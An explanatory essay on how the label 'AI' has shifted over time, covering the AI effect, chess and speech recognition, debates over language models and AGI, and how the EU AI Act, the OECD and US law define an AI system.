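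If people deny that working systems are AI out of pride, they should discount a neural network's successes like any other machine's. If they do so because they understand how the systems work, as Brooks argued, neural networks should keep the name for a long time, because even the people who train them cannot explain in detail how they reach an answer. Events since 2012 fit Brooks's explanation better, though companies also had commercial reasons to use the name.

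### Chess, speech and business rules

Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which helped make Tesler's remark famous, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everybody at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997 by searching about 200 million positions a second, and it could do nothing except play chess. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in February 1996, when an earlier version won one game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't.

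IBM's speech recognition work fell outside AI because of its method, much as neural networks did, and not because it succeeded. *Prospect* lists dictation software among the useful products that had come out of AI research without anybody noticing, but inside IBM, the work of Fred Jelinek's group had never been called AI. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the linguist Yorick Wilks observed in 1977 that almost all AI language programs put a strong emphasis on knowledge. Jelinek, who joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist, used a statistical method that did without it.

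By the end of the 1990s, veterans of the IBM and Carnegie Mellon speech groups were selling programs that transcribed continuous speech on home computers. The same basic approach reached smartphones in 2011, when Apple built its Siri assistant into the iPhone.

Expert-system rules stopped being called AI and became "business logic" because the market crashed, not because the rules had succeeded. They worked about as well as before, and no one had decided that applying rules had become less intelligent.

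| Case | Earlier | What happened | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | People treat good chess as a sign of intelligence | Deep Blue beats Kasparov in 1997 | Many people stop treating it as one |
| IBM's speech recognition | AI to ARPA, not AI inside IBM | Faster computers and more text | A product with a technical name |
| Expert-system rules | AI, in the 1980s | The market collapses | Business logic |
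| Neural networks | Mostly not AI, from the 1970s to the 2000s | They win contests from 2012 | AI |

Only chess fits McCorduck's description, and AI researchers still regarded chess programs as part of AI. People's opinion of chess changed instead. The AI effect therefore seems to be a poor guide to how the label "AI" is applied, but a better guide to how a task's reputation changes.

Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things at which people are, for the moment, better. (*Communications of the ACM* misprints this as "machines are better".) The field once adopted this definition, under which a problem stops counting as AI when machines outperform people at it, whether or not anyone feels threatened.

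### What experiments have found

The best-known experiments are by Santoro and Monin, two social psychologists then at Stanford. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the best Go players, they noticed that conversation tended to drift to what AI still could not do (Simmons, 2023, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?*).

The researchers listed 20 human attributes. Ten were shared with AI, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces, and ten seemed distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love. The researchers then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones, which matched the researchers' division.

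For the main experiment, Santoro and Monin split about 800 people into two groups. One group read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. Both groups then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the distinctive attributes, such as personality, morality and relationships. The researchers had also predicted that these readers would give lower ratings to the shared attributes, but they did not.

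Later experiments addressed other explanations, such as the possibility that participants were guessing what the researchers wanted to hear. In one, mentioning advances in AI was enough to produce the change. The five studies had 5,111 participants in total.

Santoro and Monin named their finding the AI effect, but it differs from what Tesler described. If intelligence were whatever machines haven't done yet, participants should have rated logic and language lower, because machines now do both. A person can consistently believe that logic takes intelligence, that computers have it, and that love matters more to being human. The participants also gave their ratings soon after reading a single article, so the ratings are weak evidence of how opinions change over decades. Santoro and Monin note that the participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT appeared, and wonder whether people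 who now use such tools routinely still feel threatened.

*Moving the Goal Posts* comes closer to testing whether standards change. It reports that after ChatGPT's release, people in Reddit's art forums and critics on the website Artnet gave more weight to criteria that do not apply to AI. This shift could have other causes, since much else happened in those years. But in an online experiment, people who first evaluated a sculpture made by AI also gave more weight to such criteria when they then judged a sculpture made by a person. People who saw only human work did not. So machines can change the standards by which people judge each other as well as those by which they judge machines.

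Other experiments have had the opposite result. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people who deal with AI agents that seem to have social and emotional abilities come to see the agents as having humanlike minds, and then rate actual people as less human. When the agents' abilities were unlike anything a human has, judgements of people instead moved away from judgements of the agents, which is closer to what Santoro and Monin found. Whether a capable machine makes people seem more or less special may therefore depend on what the machine is good at.

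Wounded pride isn't needed to explain why people stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) suggests that people stopped treating arithmetic as a sign of intelligence because calculators made correct arithmetic available to everyone, and that spellcheckers and search engines may be having the same effect on spelling and general knowledge. An examiner can no longer learn much about a person from an ability that anyone can have by buying a calculator.

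### Moved goalposts or a poor test?

When a machine succeeds at a task, it may show that the task was never a good test of intelligence. People who complain of the AI effect assume that the test was good and that critics abandoned it out of prejudice.

An essay in The American Scholar makes this argument about chess, claiming that Deep Blue "does not play chess at all" because the game evolved over centuries as a challenge for human players. That conclusion goes too far, since Deep Blue obeyed the rules and won, but the premise is sound. People cannot look at 200 million positions a second, as Deep Blue could, so they need some other ability to play well, such as judgement or a good memory for patterns. Chess therefore measures that ability in people.

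Experimental evidence suggests that this kind of mistake is common. In *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024), researchers paid people for accurate predictions of which tasks an AI would get right. The participants relied heavily on how hard each task would be for a human, and they treated success at one task as a sign of general ability that would carry over to other tasks. Both habits work well for predicting people. Someone who applies them to Deep Blue will expect too much of it, learn that it cannot hold a conversation, and conclude that playing chess well does not prove much after all. An onlooker could easily mistake this correction for moving the goalposts.

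Knowing when an objection first appeared helps to tell a serious objection from an excuse. Critics who rejected a test long before any machine passed it did not invent their reasons to avoid conceding defeat. It also helps to know what people expected of a machine that passed. Hofstadter had written that a chess program that could beat everybody would have general intelligence. Deep Blue did not have it, so he was right to revise his view of chess. A critic who means the objection seriously should also apply it to people. Monin complains that each advance in AI is dismissed as only mimicry and pattern matching, though humans also learn by imitation.

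The Turing test does well by the first of these standards. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the test in 2025, when judges who talked to both for five minutes picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. The result drew little attention, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* treats this reaction as an example of shifting standards. But the objections to the test were old. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned its users' statements into questions, had shown how easily a very simple program can seem to understand. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra later said that asking whether machines can think was about as relevant as asking whether submarines can swim.

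According to Communications of the ACM, the test had also disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1970s and 1980s because the field's early predictions had become embarrassing. In that case, AI's own supporters changed the goal while their machines were failing, which complaints about the AI effect leave out. These examples contradict Krašovec's claim that the denial only ever comes afterwards.

Mathematics is now the hardest case to judge. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. The timing looks suspicious, because AI was just becoming good at solving problems.

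The idea is much older. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued that mathematicians are trying to advance human understanding. His example was the first proof of the four-colour theorem, in which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken relied on a computer in 1976 to check a huge number of cases. Thurston thought the resulting unease came from a continuing desire for a proof that people could understand, and had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. He died in 2012, so his essay shows only that the standard existed, not that each of the 25 already held it. The Fields Medal has also often gone to people who solved famous problems. Mathematicians probably valued both understanding and solving problems, and did not have to choose between them while the only way to solve a hard problem was to understand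 it.

### Are language models really AI?

Today's argument is mostly about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang called "artificial intelligence" a "poor choice of words" from the 1950s that leads people to use verbs such as "learn" and "understand" for machines that are not sentient. He would have preferred "applied statistics".

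In *Communications of the ACM*, Thomas Haigh accepts that most current AI systems model the statistical properties of large collections of data, but points out that the methods that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics or probability. "Applied statistics" would therefore be a worse name than "artificial intelligence" for the field's whole history.

"Applied statistics" is a fair description of how a language model works, but someone who knows only that about a program cannot tell whether it can transcribe speech, let alone prove a theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI models that are no less statistical than the ones Chiang was describing proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. The company published a version of the proof that a computer can check line by line.

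Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objects more broadly that "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) lists systems that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text. She regards these as separate systems, each built for its own purpose. Selling them under one name suggests that a single flexible machine does all these tasks.

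Bender thinks chatbots give the other products credibility they don't deserve. Readers make sense of any text by imagining what its author knew and wanted to convey. They do this automatically, so when a machine produces fluent text, they imagine a mind that isn't there. This is the ELIZA effect, and she calls AI a parlour trick that depends on it. A company can then use the impression a chatbot makes to sell something different, such as software that supposedly recognises criminals from their faces.

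Bender also describes products that are literally not AI because people do the work, so objecting to the label doesn't require a theory of intelligence. She cites reports that workers in India handled the automatic checkout in Amazon's shops, and that human engineers did the work of a supposed AI software engineer.

Bender's point about separate systems was stronger a few years ago. One language model can now translate, write programs, answer questions about photographs and prove theorems. In November 2026 OpenAI reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so some separation remains. The word "AI" also still covers face matching and product recommendations, which to a user have little in common with a chatbot. Her advice to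 name the particular technology under discussion remains good.

Haigh, who also objects to the brand, worries about what it leads customers to expect. Fictional computers such as HAL in *2001* are murderous but highly rational. People expected the same rationality from ChatGPT, including Steven Schwartz, a lawyer who submitted a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the other side challenged him, he asked ChatGPT for copies of the decisions, and it invented those too. Haigh called language models "engines of bullshit", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth.

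He backed this up with the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. ChatGPT explained the classic version correctly. Haigh then made six small changes, each of which removed the advantage of switching, but ChatGPT still recommended switching every time. In one version, it told the contestant to choose another door even though the host had already revealed the car. Haigh concluded that ChatGPT was only faking an understanding of logic.

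That was a good test of the models of 2024, but it no longer supports the general claim that language models cannot reason outside their training data, since they have now solved problems that no human had solved. His worry about expectations has held up better, though for a new reason. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary office work. Wu (2026) reports these figures in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would count as AGI having really arrived?"), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Few people would expect such a gap in a brilliant mathematician, so anyone who takes "intelligence" to mean what it means in a person will trust the machine with the wrong jobs.

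The journalist Garrison Lovely defends the term "AI" in a book excerpt published in Obsolete. He argues that since about 2012 a single approach, deep learning, has driven progress in nearly every area, relying each time on data, computing power and better algorithms. In his view, this shared approach makes AI a coherent subject now, as it was not before. He advises people to stop arguing about what real thinking is and to ask what AI can do and how quickly that is changing.

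Lovely's own answer relied on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length rose from about 50 minutes in March 2025 to just under 12 hours in February 2026. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* gave up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks. Lovely also reports the main caveat, which is METR's finding that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed automatic tests.

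Lovely is more convincing than Bender on whether AI is a coherent category, at least for the systems that attract most of the money. But if deep learning is what makes AI coherent, then chess programs and expert systems are AI in name only. Krašovec goes further, even though his article criticises people who deny that machines are intelligent. He says that early symbolic AI, which is half the field's history, was unintelligent because it only carried out preset rules, whereas deep learning makes autonomous decisions in response to its data. In the 1970s symbolic researchers said almost the reverse.

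He explains the denials by saying that people cannot separate intelligence from self-awareness. They are sure that the machine is not aware of anything, so they conclude that it cannot be intelligent. He is right that the conclusion does not follow. This reply seems to apply to Chiang's complaint about "sentience", but it does not apply to Haigh's, which was about wrong answers.

### Has artificial general intelligence arrived?

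Many people who call language models AI refuse to call them artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, in a little-noticed article about military technology. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?") describes how a group of researchers arrived at it separately a few years later. They were planning a book about the field's original ambition and felt that "AI" had come to mean almost any clever program. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the name. Gubrud, whom the group did not know, said in an online discussion around 2005 that he had used it first.

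The founders of AGI therefore thought that people were using "AI" too freely, while those who complain of the AI effect think that people are too reluctant to use it. Both could find examples, since companies apply the term to their own products more freely than critics do.

No single definition of AGI has won. Huxiu and Wu describe four main approaches.

| Who | What counts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (charter of 2018) | "Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
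| Google DeepMind | Five levels, according to how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks |
| François Chollet, creator of the ARC-AGI tests | How efficiently a system learns something new |
| Anthropic, which prefers "powerful AI" | Abilities that bring serious risks or greatly speed up scientific research |

A system can satisfy one of these definitions and fail another. The lowest level of DeepMind's scale, "emerging AGI", is the easiest to meet, and DeepMind's researchers already placed ChatGPT there in 2023. *Summits and Goalposts* notes that today's best systems have "surpassed some people's definitions of AGI, while falling well short of others'". A loose idea of AGI was useful when AGI was far away, but it is too vague now that AGI is close.

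In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that OpenAI's model o3 was AGI, and asked doubters how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. The larger dispute started on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists "Welcome to the AGI era". When asked whether the company was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test.

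Others disagreed at once. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) gathered responses from Australian specialists. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs Chollet's tests, called Astra an important advance in generality but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term.

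The test result behind the excitement depends heavily on what people choose to measure. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the goal, learn how the environment behaves and plan its moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that ARC Prize uses for every company's models. It scored 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses what it learned earlier. Wu argues that the lower figure is closer to the ability of the model alone and the higher one to that of a complete system tuned for the job. Both are real results, but the word "systems" in OpenAI's charter favours the higher figure, and people can usually rely on their memory when they solve puzzles too.

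The harder question under the charter's standard is whether Astra can do economically valuable work. It scored 41.4 per cent on office tasks and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks. Huxiu adds that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50 per cent success rate, but only for about 70 minutes at 80 per cent. It also describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco on its own. The AI fell behind with the rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. Running a small shop is economically valuable work, and many people do it better than this AI did.

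Chollet is the most obvious person to suspect of changing the criteria after a machine met them, because ARC-AGI-3 is the third version of a test that machines keep beating. When o3 scored up to 87.5 per cent on the first version in December 2024, he wrote that passing it did not amount to AGI. He said AGI would have arrived when nobody could think up tasks that were easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. He announced this rule on the day a machine did well, which is suspicious. But he has kept to it since, and it can be met. If ARC Prize tries to design a fourth version and cannot find any such tasks, Chollet will have to concede that AGI has arrived.

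OpenAI, by contrast, loosened its standard for AGI in practice. Its charter still has a demanding definition, but Brockman welcomed the AGI era without claiming that Astra met that definition.

The term AGI also used to have legal force. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and its special access to OpenAI's technology was to last until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and Microsoft from disputing the declaration. On 28 October 2025 the two companies agreed that an expert panel would have to verify any such declaration, and that Microsoft's rights would cover models built after AGI until 2032. By September 2026 they had replaced the AGI trigger with a fixed term, so Brockman's use of the word had no financial consequences for either company. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI had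 no reason not to use it. This seems to fit the pattern Gieryn described, since the companies were careful about what counted as AGI only while money depended on it.

Wu reports that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AGI to blend smoothly into growth already under way, so that people looking back would find no change in the growth rate to mark its arrival. If he is right, asking for the date AGI arrives is a mistake under any definition.

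Huxiu's article concludes more firmly that AGI has not arrived, arguing that the dispute would have ended if a machine had really crossed the threshold. This does not follow, because people can agree on everything a machine does and still disagree about what to call it, particularly when four definitions are in use. People were still arguing over whether neural networks should count as AI years after AlexNet had shown that they worked.

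## How do laws and standards decide what counts as AI?

Whether a product counts as AI can determine a company's legal duties. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as judging whether somebody should get a loan. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These rules apply only to software that meets the Act's definition of an "AI system".

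Legislators can define AI by technique, listing the methods that count, or by function, describing what a system does. The EU started with a list of techniques but ended up with a definition based more on function.

### The list of 2021

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed to cover software that used at least one technique from an annex and could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by people. The annex had three groups:

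- machine learning, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including symbolic reasoning and expert systems
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (which revises probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods

The first two groups put neural networks alongside symbolic AI, which few textbooks of the 1970s or 1980s had done. The third group was much broader because it included methods that programs use to fit a line to sales figures or look for the shortest route to an address.

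*Everything is an AI Technique* (2021), a post on the personal blog Minimize Regret, approved of the annex because it "includes everything". A good argument for that view is that someone unfairly refused a loan suffers equally whether the bank used a neural network or a formula from a statistics course. Commercial lawyers were less happy with this breadth. *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022), published by Technology's Legal Edge, called the original definition a helpful starting point that risked catching many fairly simple systems.

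In comments collected by the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, one government objected that a definition centred on software might miss AI built purely in hardware. Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron, which stored its weights in physical components, would have been an example.

### Narrowing it

After eighteen governments sent written comments on the first part of the proposal, the Council of the EU produced a compromise text in November 2021, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It added that an AI system must work out how to reach its objectives by "learning, reasoning or modelling". This was meant to exclude traditional software that is "normally not considered as artificial intelligence".

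This is a weak standard because it makes the law depend on how people use the term "AI". In 1977, people in the main AI laboratories did not normally consider neural networks to be AI either.

A year later the governments dropped the third group. Their agreed text limited AI to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches, to distinguish it from more classical software (Council of the EU, 2022). It also required a system to operate with "elements of autonomy" (WSGR Data Advisor, *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act*, 2022). The employers' federation BusinessEurope praised the more focused definition. Companies have an obvious reason to want fewer of their products to count as AI in law, even if they advertise them as AI.

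The European Parliament abandoned the list of techniques in June 2023. It instead based its definition on that of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, as the law firm bpv Grigorescu's *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence* explains.

### The OECD's wording

The OECD's 2019 definition covered machines that pursue "human-defined objectives" by producing predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect their physical or digital surroundings. The OECD described these systems as operating with varying levels of autonomy and did not specify any technique.

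Language models fitted this badly. They produce text, which is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision, and they pick up many of their working aims from training data instead of receiving them from a person. In November 2023 the OECD revised the definition, saying that it wanted to keep it technically accurate and to reflect developments such as generative AI. It made four main changes:

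- Objectives may be "explicit or implicit", and the words "human-defined" are gone.
- "Content" joins the list of outputs, to make clear that generative systems count.
- A system "infers" from its input how to generate those outputs.
- Systems differ in their "adaptiveness after deployment" as well as their autonomy, because some go on changing after their developers release them.

The final AI Act follows this definition almost word for word. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that has some autonomy, may keep adapting in use, and "infers" from its input how to produce results such as content, decisions or predictions. The term "machine-based" also addresses the objection about hardware.

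The Act's main text defines AI by function, and now relies mainly on the word "infers" to make the distinction that a list of techniques made in 2021. That word is hard to apply without naming techniques, so the legislators named them again in *Recital 12*, an explanatory passage. The recital lists machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches that "infer from encoded knowledge". It excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

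### What the Commission leaves out

The EU AI Act's definition of AI took effect on 2 February 2025. The European Commission published a draft of its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) four days later and adopted the final version on 29 July. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they are the most detailed official attempt to say which programs are not AI.

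The Commission treats two of the Act's requirements as easy to meet. Adaptiveness is optional, since the Act's definition uses the word "may", and the autonomy requirement excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. The main test is inference, which the Commission calls "a key, indispensable condition". It adds that its reading does not contradict the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which defines inference as reasoning from known premises. Because the standard allows a premise to be a fact, a rule, a model or raw data, its definition fits symbolic AI and neural networks equally well.

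The Commission then describes four kinds of system that fall outside:

| Kind of system | The Commission's example |
|---|---|
| Aids to mathematical optimisation | A model that speeds up a weather simulation |
| Basic data processing | A database search for everyone who bought a product last month |
| Classical heuristics (rules of thumb for finding good solutions quickly) | A chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules |
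| Simple prediction | Using last week's average temperature to predict tomorrow's |

Excluding the database search is uncontroversial, but excluding the chess program is harder to accept. Symbolic AI researchers counted such programs among their proudest achievements for forty years, and Deep Blue chose its moves in essentially this way. The Commission also contradicts itself, because a few pages earlier it lists "search and optimisation methods" among the AI techniques.

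In the weather example, the model learns from data to approximate processes such as the behaviour of clouds, and passes its results to an ordinary physics simulation. Researchers often use neural networks for this, so on the Commission's reading a neural network can again fall outside AI. The Commission's reason is that the model only makes an established calculation faster, whereas in the 1970s people objected to the method.

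The Commission also suggests that a system may be mere data processing if people have used it "in consolidated manner for many years". This comes close to writing the AI effect into legal guidance, since a method could stop counting as AI by becoming familiar. Widrow's self-correcting filter, the "neural net with one neuron" in cheap modems, would be a good candidate for exclusion. The Commission offers age only as an indication, and it should not count for more than that, because neural networks are older than the expert systems that the guidelines include.

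In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the guidelines for leaving out too much. It objected in particular to the passage on simple prediction, which states that such systems may technically be machine learning but excludes them "due to [their] performance". The organisation called this an excuse, and the passage is still in the final version. The criticism is fair, because Article 3(1) does not make whether a system counts as AI depend on how well it performs, and a crude predictor can do more damage than a good one.

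The Commission has an answer to the wider complaint, because *Recital 12* requires an AI system to go beyond "basic data processing" and officials had to draw a lower limit somewhere. Without one, a spreadsheet that calculates an average might count as AI. A broad definition would also burden companies less than it seems to, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to be subject to no obligations under the Act. But this also weakens the case for the exclusions. If calling a chess program AI has no consequences, there was little need to exclude it. The exclusions matter mainly where a simple method is used to make serious decisions about people.

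### The American wording

The definition of AI in the US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 begins almost exactly like the OECD's 2019 definition. It then adds that AI systems use inputs from machines and people to perceive environments, "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner", and use those models to formulate options. Joe Biden and Donald Trump both used this definition in executive orders.

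The OECD's experts had described the middle step in similar words in 2019, but they allowed people to build the model "manually", an option Congress left out. Read literally, the American definition requires the model to come from automatic analysis, which fits machine learning but may exclude hand-written rules.

An earlier US definition, in the defence act for fiscal year 2019, gives neural networks as an example of systems "designed to think or act like a human". In 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies that this definition excludes systems whose behaviour follows only human-defined rules, and that no system is too simple to qualify. The office's replacement guidance in 2025 kept both points.

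### Three ways to judge a loan

Suppose a bank uses software to decide whether to lend. The software could be a hand-written expert system, a simple regression or a large language model. The numbers below are illustrative.

The regression starts from three groups of past borrowers, whose debts took up 10, 30 and 50 per cent of their income. Of these groups, 95, 85 and 60 per cent repaid. The straight line that fits best is:

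expected repayment = 106.25 − 0.875 × debt share

An applicant whose debts take up 40 per cent of income gets 71.25 per cent. If the bank lends whenever the figure is at least 70 per cent, it lends to everyone whose debts take up less than about 41 per cent of income.

An experienced loan officer might have written "IF debts are below 41 per cent of income, THEN lend" without using any data. That rule and the regression would then make the same decisions about every applicant, just as the rule and the trained neuron did in the light example. Under EU law, the officer's rule still does not count as AI, because a person alone defined it. The regression may count, because it derived its numbers from data, which *Recital 12* describes as a feature of AI.

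Even so, the regression is probably outside the Act on the Commission's reading. The guidelines list linear and logistic regression as well-established methods and acknowledge that such models "have the capacity to infer", but exclude them as basic data processing. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that inference distinguishes AI. The passage is also unclear because it mainly concerns systems that speed up or approximate such methods, and a court might read it as covering only those. The question matters financially because banks have long used logistic regression to score applicants. If a scorecard with twenty inputs is not an AI system, the bank avoids the Act's high-risk duties, though data protection law still applies.

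The expert system would contain many rules that feed into each other. From "the applicant has a fixed-term contract" and "IF the contract is fixed-term, THEN income is insecure", it would derive that the applicant's income is insecure, which nobody typed in, and use that conclusion in the next rule. *Recital 12* seems to support both excluding the system, because people alone wrote the rules, and including it, because the program infers from encoded knowledge. The Commission favors inclusion and names early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI. Elsewhere it mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining what makes them different.

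Presumably, a rule-based program counts as AI in Europe if it reasons with its rules rather than only carrying them out, but no threshold separates the two. The "business logic" that companies stopped calling AI in the 1990s may therefore count as AI again there if it chains its rules together to reason.

Language models are easy to classify as AI. The Commission mentions language models that learn to predict the next piece of a sentence, and it gives GPT technology as an example of systems that generate content. The Act also regulates general-purpose models separately from the products built on them.

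| System | EU proposal of 2021 | EU law as the Commission reads it | OECD, 2023 | US act of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | In: "expert systems" | In: "infer from encoded knowledge" | In: "infers" recommendations | Probably out: no model built "in an automated manner" |
| Simple regression | In: "statistical approaches" | Probably out: "basic data processing" | In: infers "predictions" | Probably in: builds a model from data |
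| Large language model | In: "deep learning" | In: "content" | In: "content" | In: "model inference" |

The EU therefore probably counts only one of the two older methods as AI, and the United States probably counts only the other. All four texts cover the language model.

### What changed in 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change the definition of an AI system. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no changes to Article 3(1), which contains the definition.

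Legislators rewrote a different definition, that of a "safety component". AI that acts as a safety component in certain regulated products counts as high-risk. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer qualifies unless its failure would be dangerous. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the part of the Act where the high-risk rules apply directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery by August 2028.

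Two trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), objected to this in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They imagine a forklift truck whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. They call the wait for new machinery rules a limbo, and warn that any further narrowing of "safety component" could take such brakes out of the high-risk category. The first complaint is weakened by the fact that the high-risk rules for other regulated products also start in August 2028. The second is about a change that has not happened, and a brake whose failure endangers people clearly meets the current definition. But they are right that the argument has moved to what counts as "high-risk", since that is the boundary that matters to a manufacturer once almost every modern system is AI.

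The list of techniques has also come back in a smaller role. A new annex sorts AI systems into symbolic AI and expert systems, machine learning, generative AI, and emerging technologies such as AI agents. Authorities will use it to record which kinds of system each inspection body is competent to assess, not to decide whether something is AI. The Commission may update it. The first category includes systems based on search and optimisation, which makes the exclusion of chess programs look odder than before.

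The method used to build a system also still affects how much its developers must do. Developers of high-risk systems must meet quality standards for their training, validation and testing data, but if a system involves no training, as with a hand-written expert system, the standards apply only to the test data.

### Researchers and policymakers in 2019

By choosing a functional definition, legislators came closer to what AI researchers had told Krafft, Young and colleagues (2019) in two surveys. Their paper, *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, compares the surveys with 40 policy documents that governments, companies and non-profit organisations published between 2017 and 2019. It uses a scheme from Russell and Norvig's textbook to sort definitions by whether they compare machines with people or with an ideal of correct reasoning and successful action.

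In the second survey, 65 per cent of 86 researchers preferred an example definition of the ideal kind, while 57 per cent of the policy documents' definitions emphasised a comparison with humans. The word "human" appeared in 62 per cent of the documents' definitions and 28 per cent of the researchers'. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

The first survey asked 98 researchers whether particular products used AI.

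| Product | Researchers who agreed |
|---|---|
| Siri, Apple's voice assistant | 93% |
| Automatic licence plate readers | 80% |
| Software that compares police booking photos | 74% |
| Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner | 60% |
| Infrared camera | 11% |
| Binoculars | 0% |

Earlier research in Seattle had found that city employees did not regard licence plate readers or booking photo software as AI. A law about AI would have little effect on such police technologies if the officials applying it did not realise it covered them. Krafft and colleagues argued that definitions based on human likeness draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use.

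The evidence is only suggestive. The respondents were volunteers, mostly from mailing lists. Only 18 of them wrote a definition, and the two people who classified those definitions initially agreed on just 56 per cent. Some of the documents came from companies such as Microsoft, so they are an imperfect guide to what legislators thought. The study also predates ChatGPT, which has probably changed both groups' idea of a typical AI system.

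Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's 2019 definition partly because the phrase "human-defined objectives" made clear that a system's goals are human goals. The OECD removed that phrase in 2023.

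## What does this history imply for labelling future systems?

People who work on an unfashionable method often cite neural networks in its defence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Around 1970, most AI researchers judged that neural networks would not lead to intelligent machines.
2. They were wrong.
3. Most AI researchers now think the same about method X.
4. So nobody should dismiss method X.

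Whether the second premise is true depends on what the researchers had claimed. Those who said in 1966 that nobody knew how to train a network with several layers were right, and this remained true for about twenty years. Only those who said that nobody ever would were wrong.

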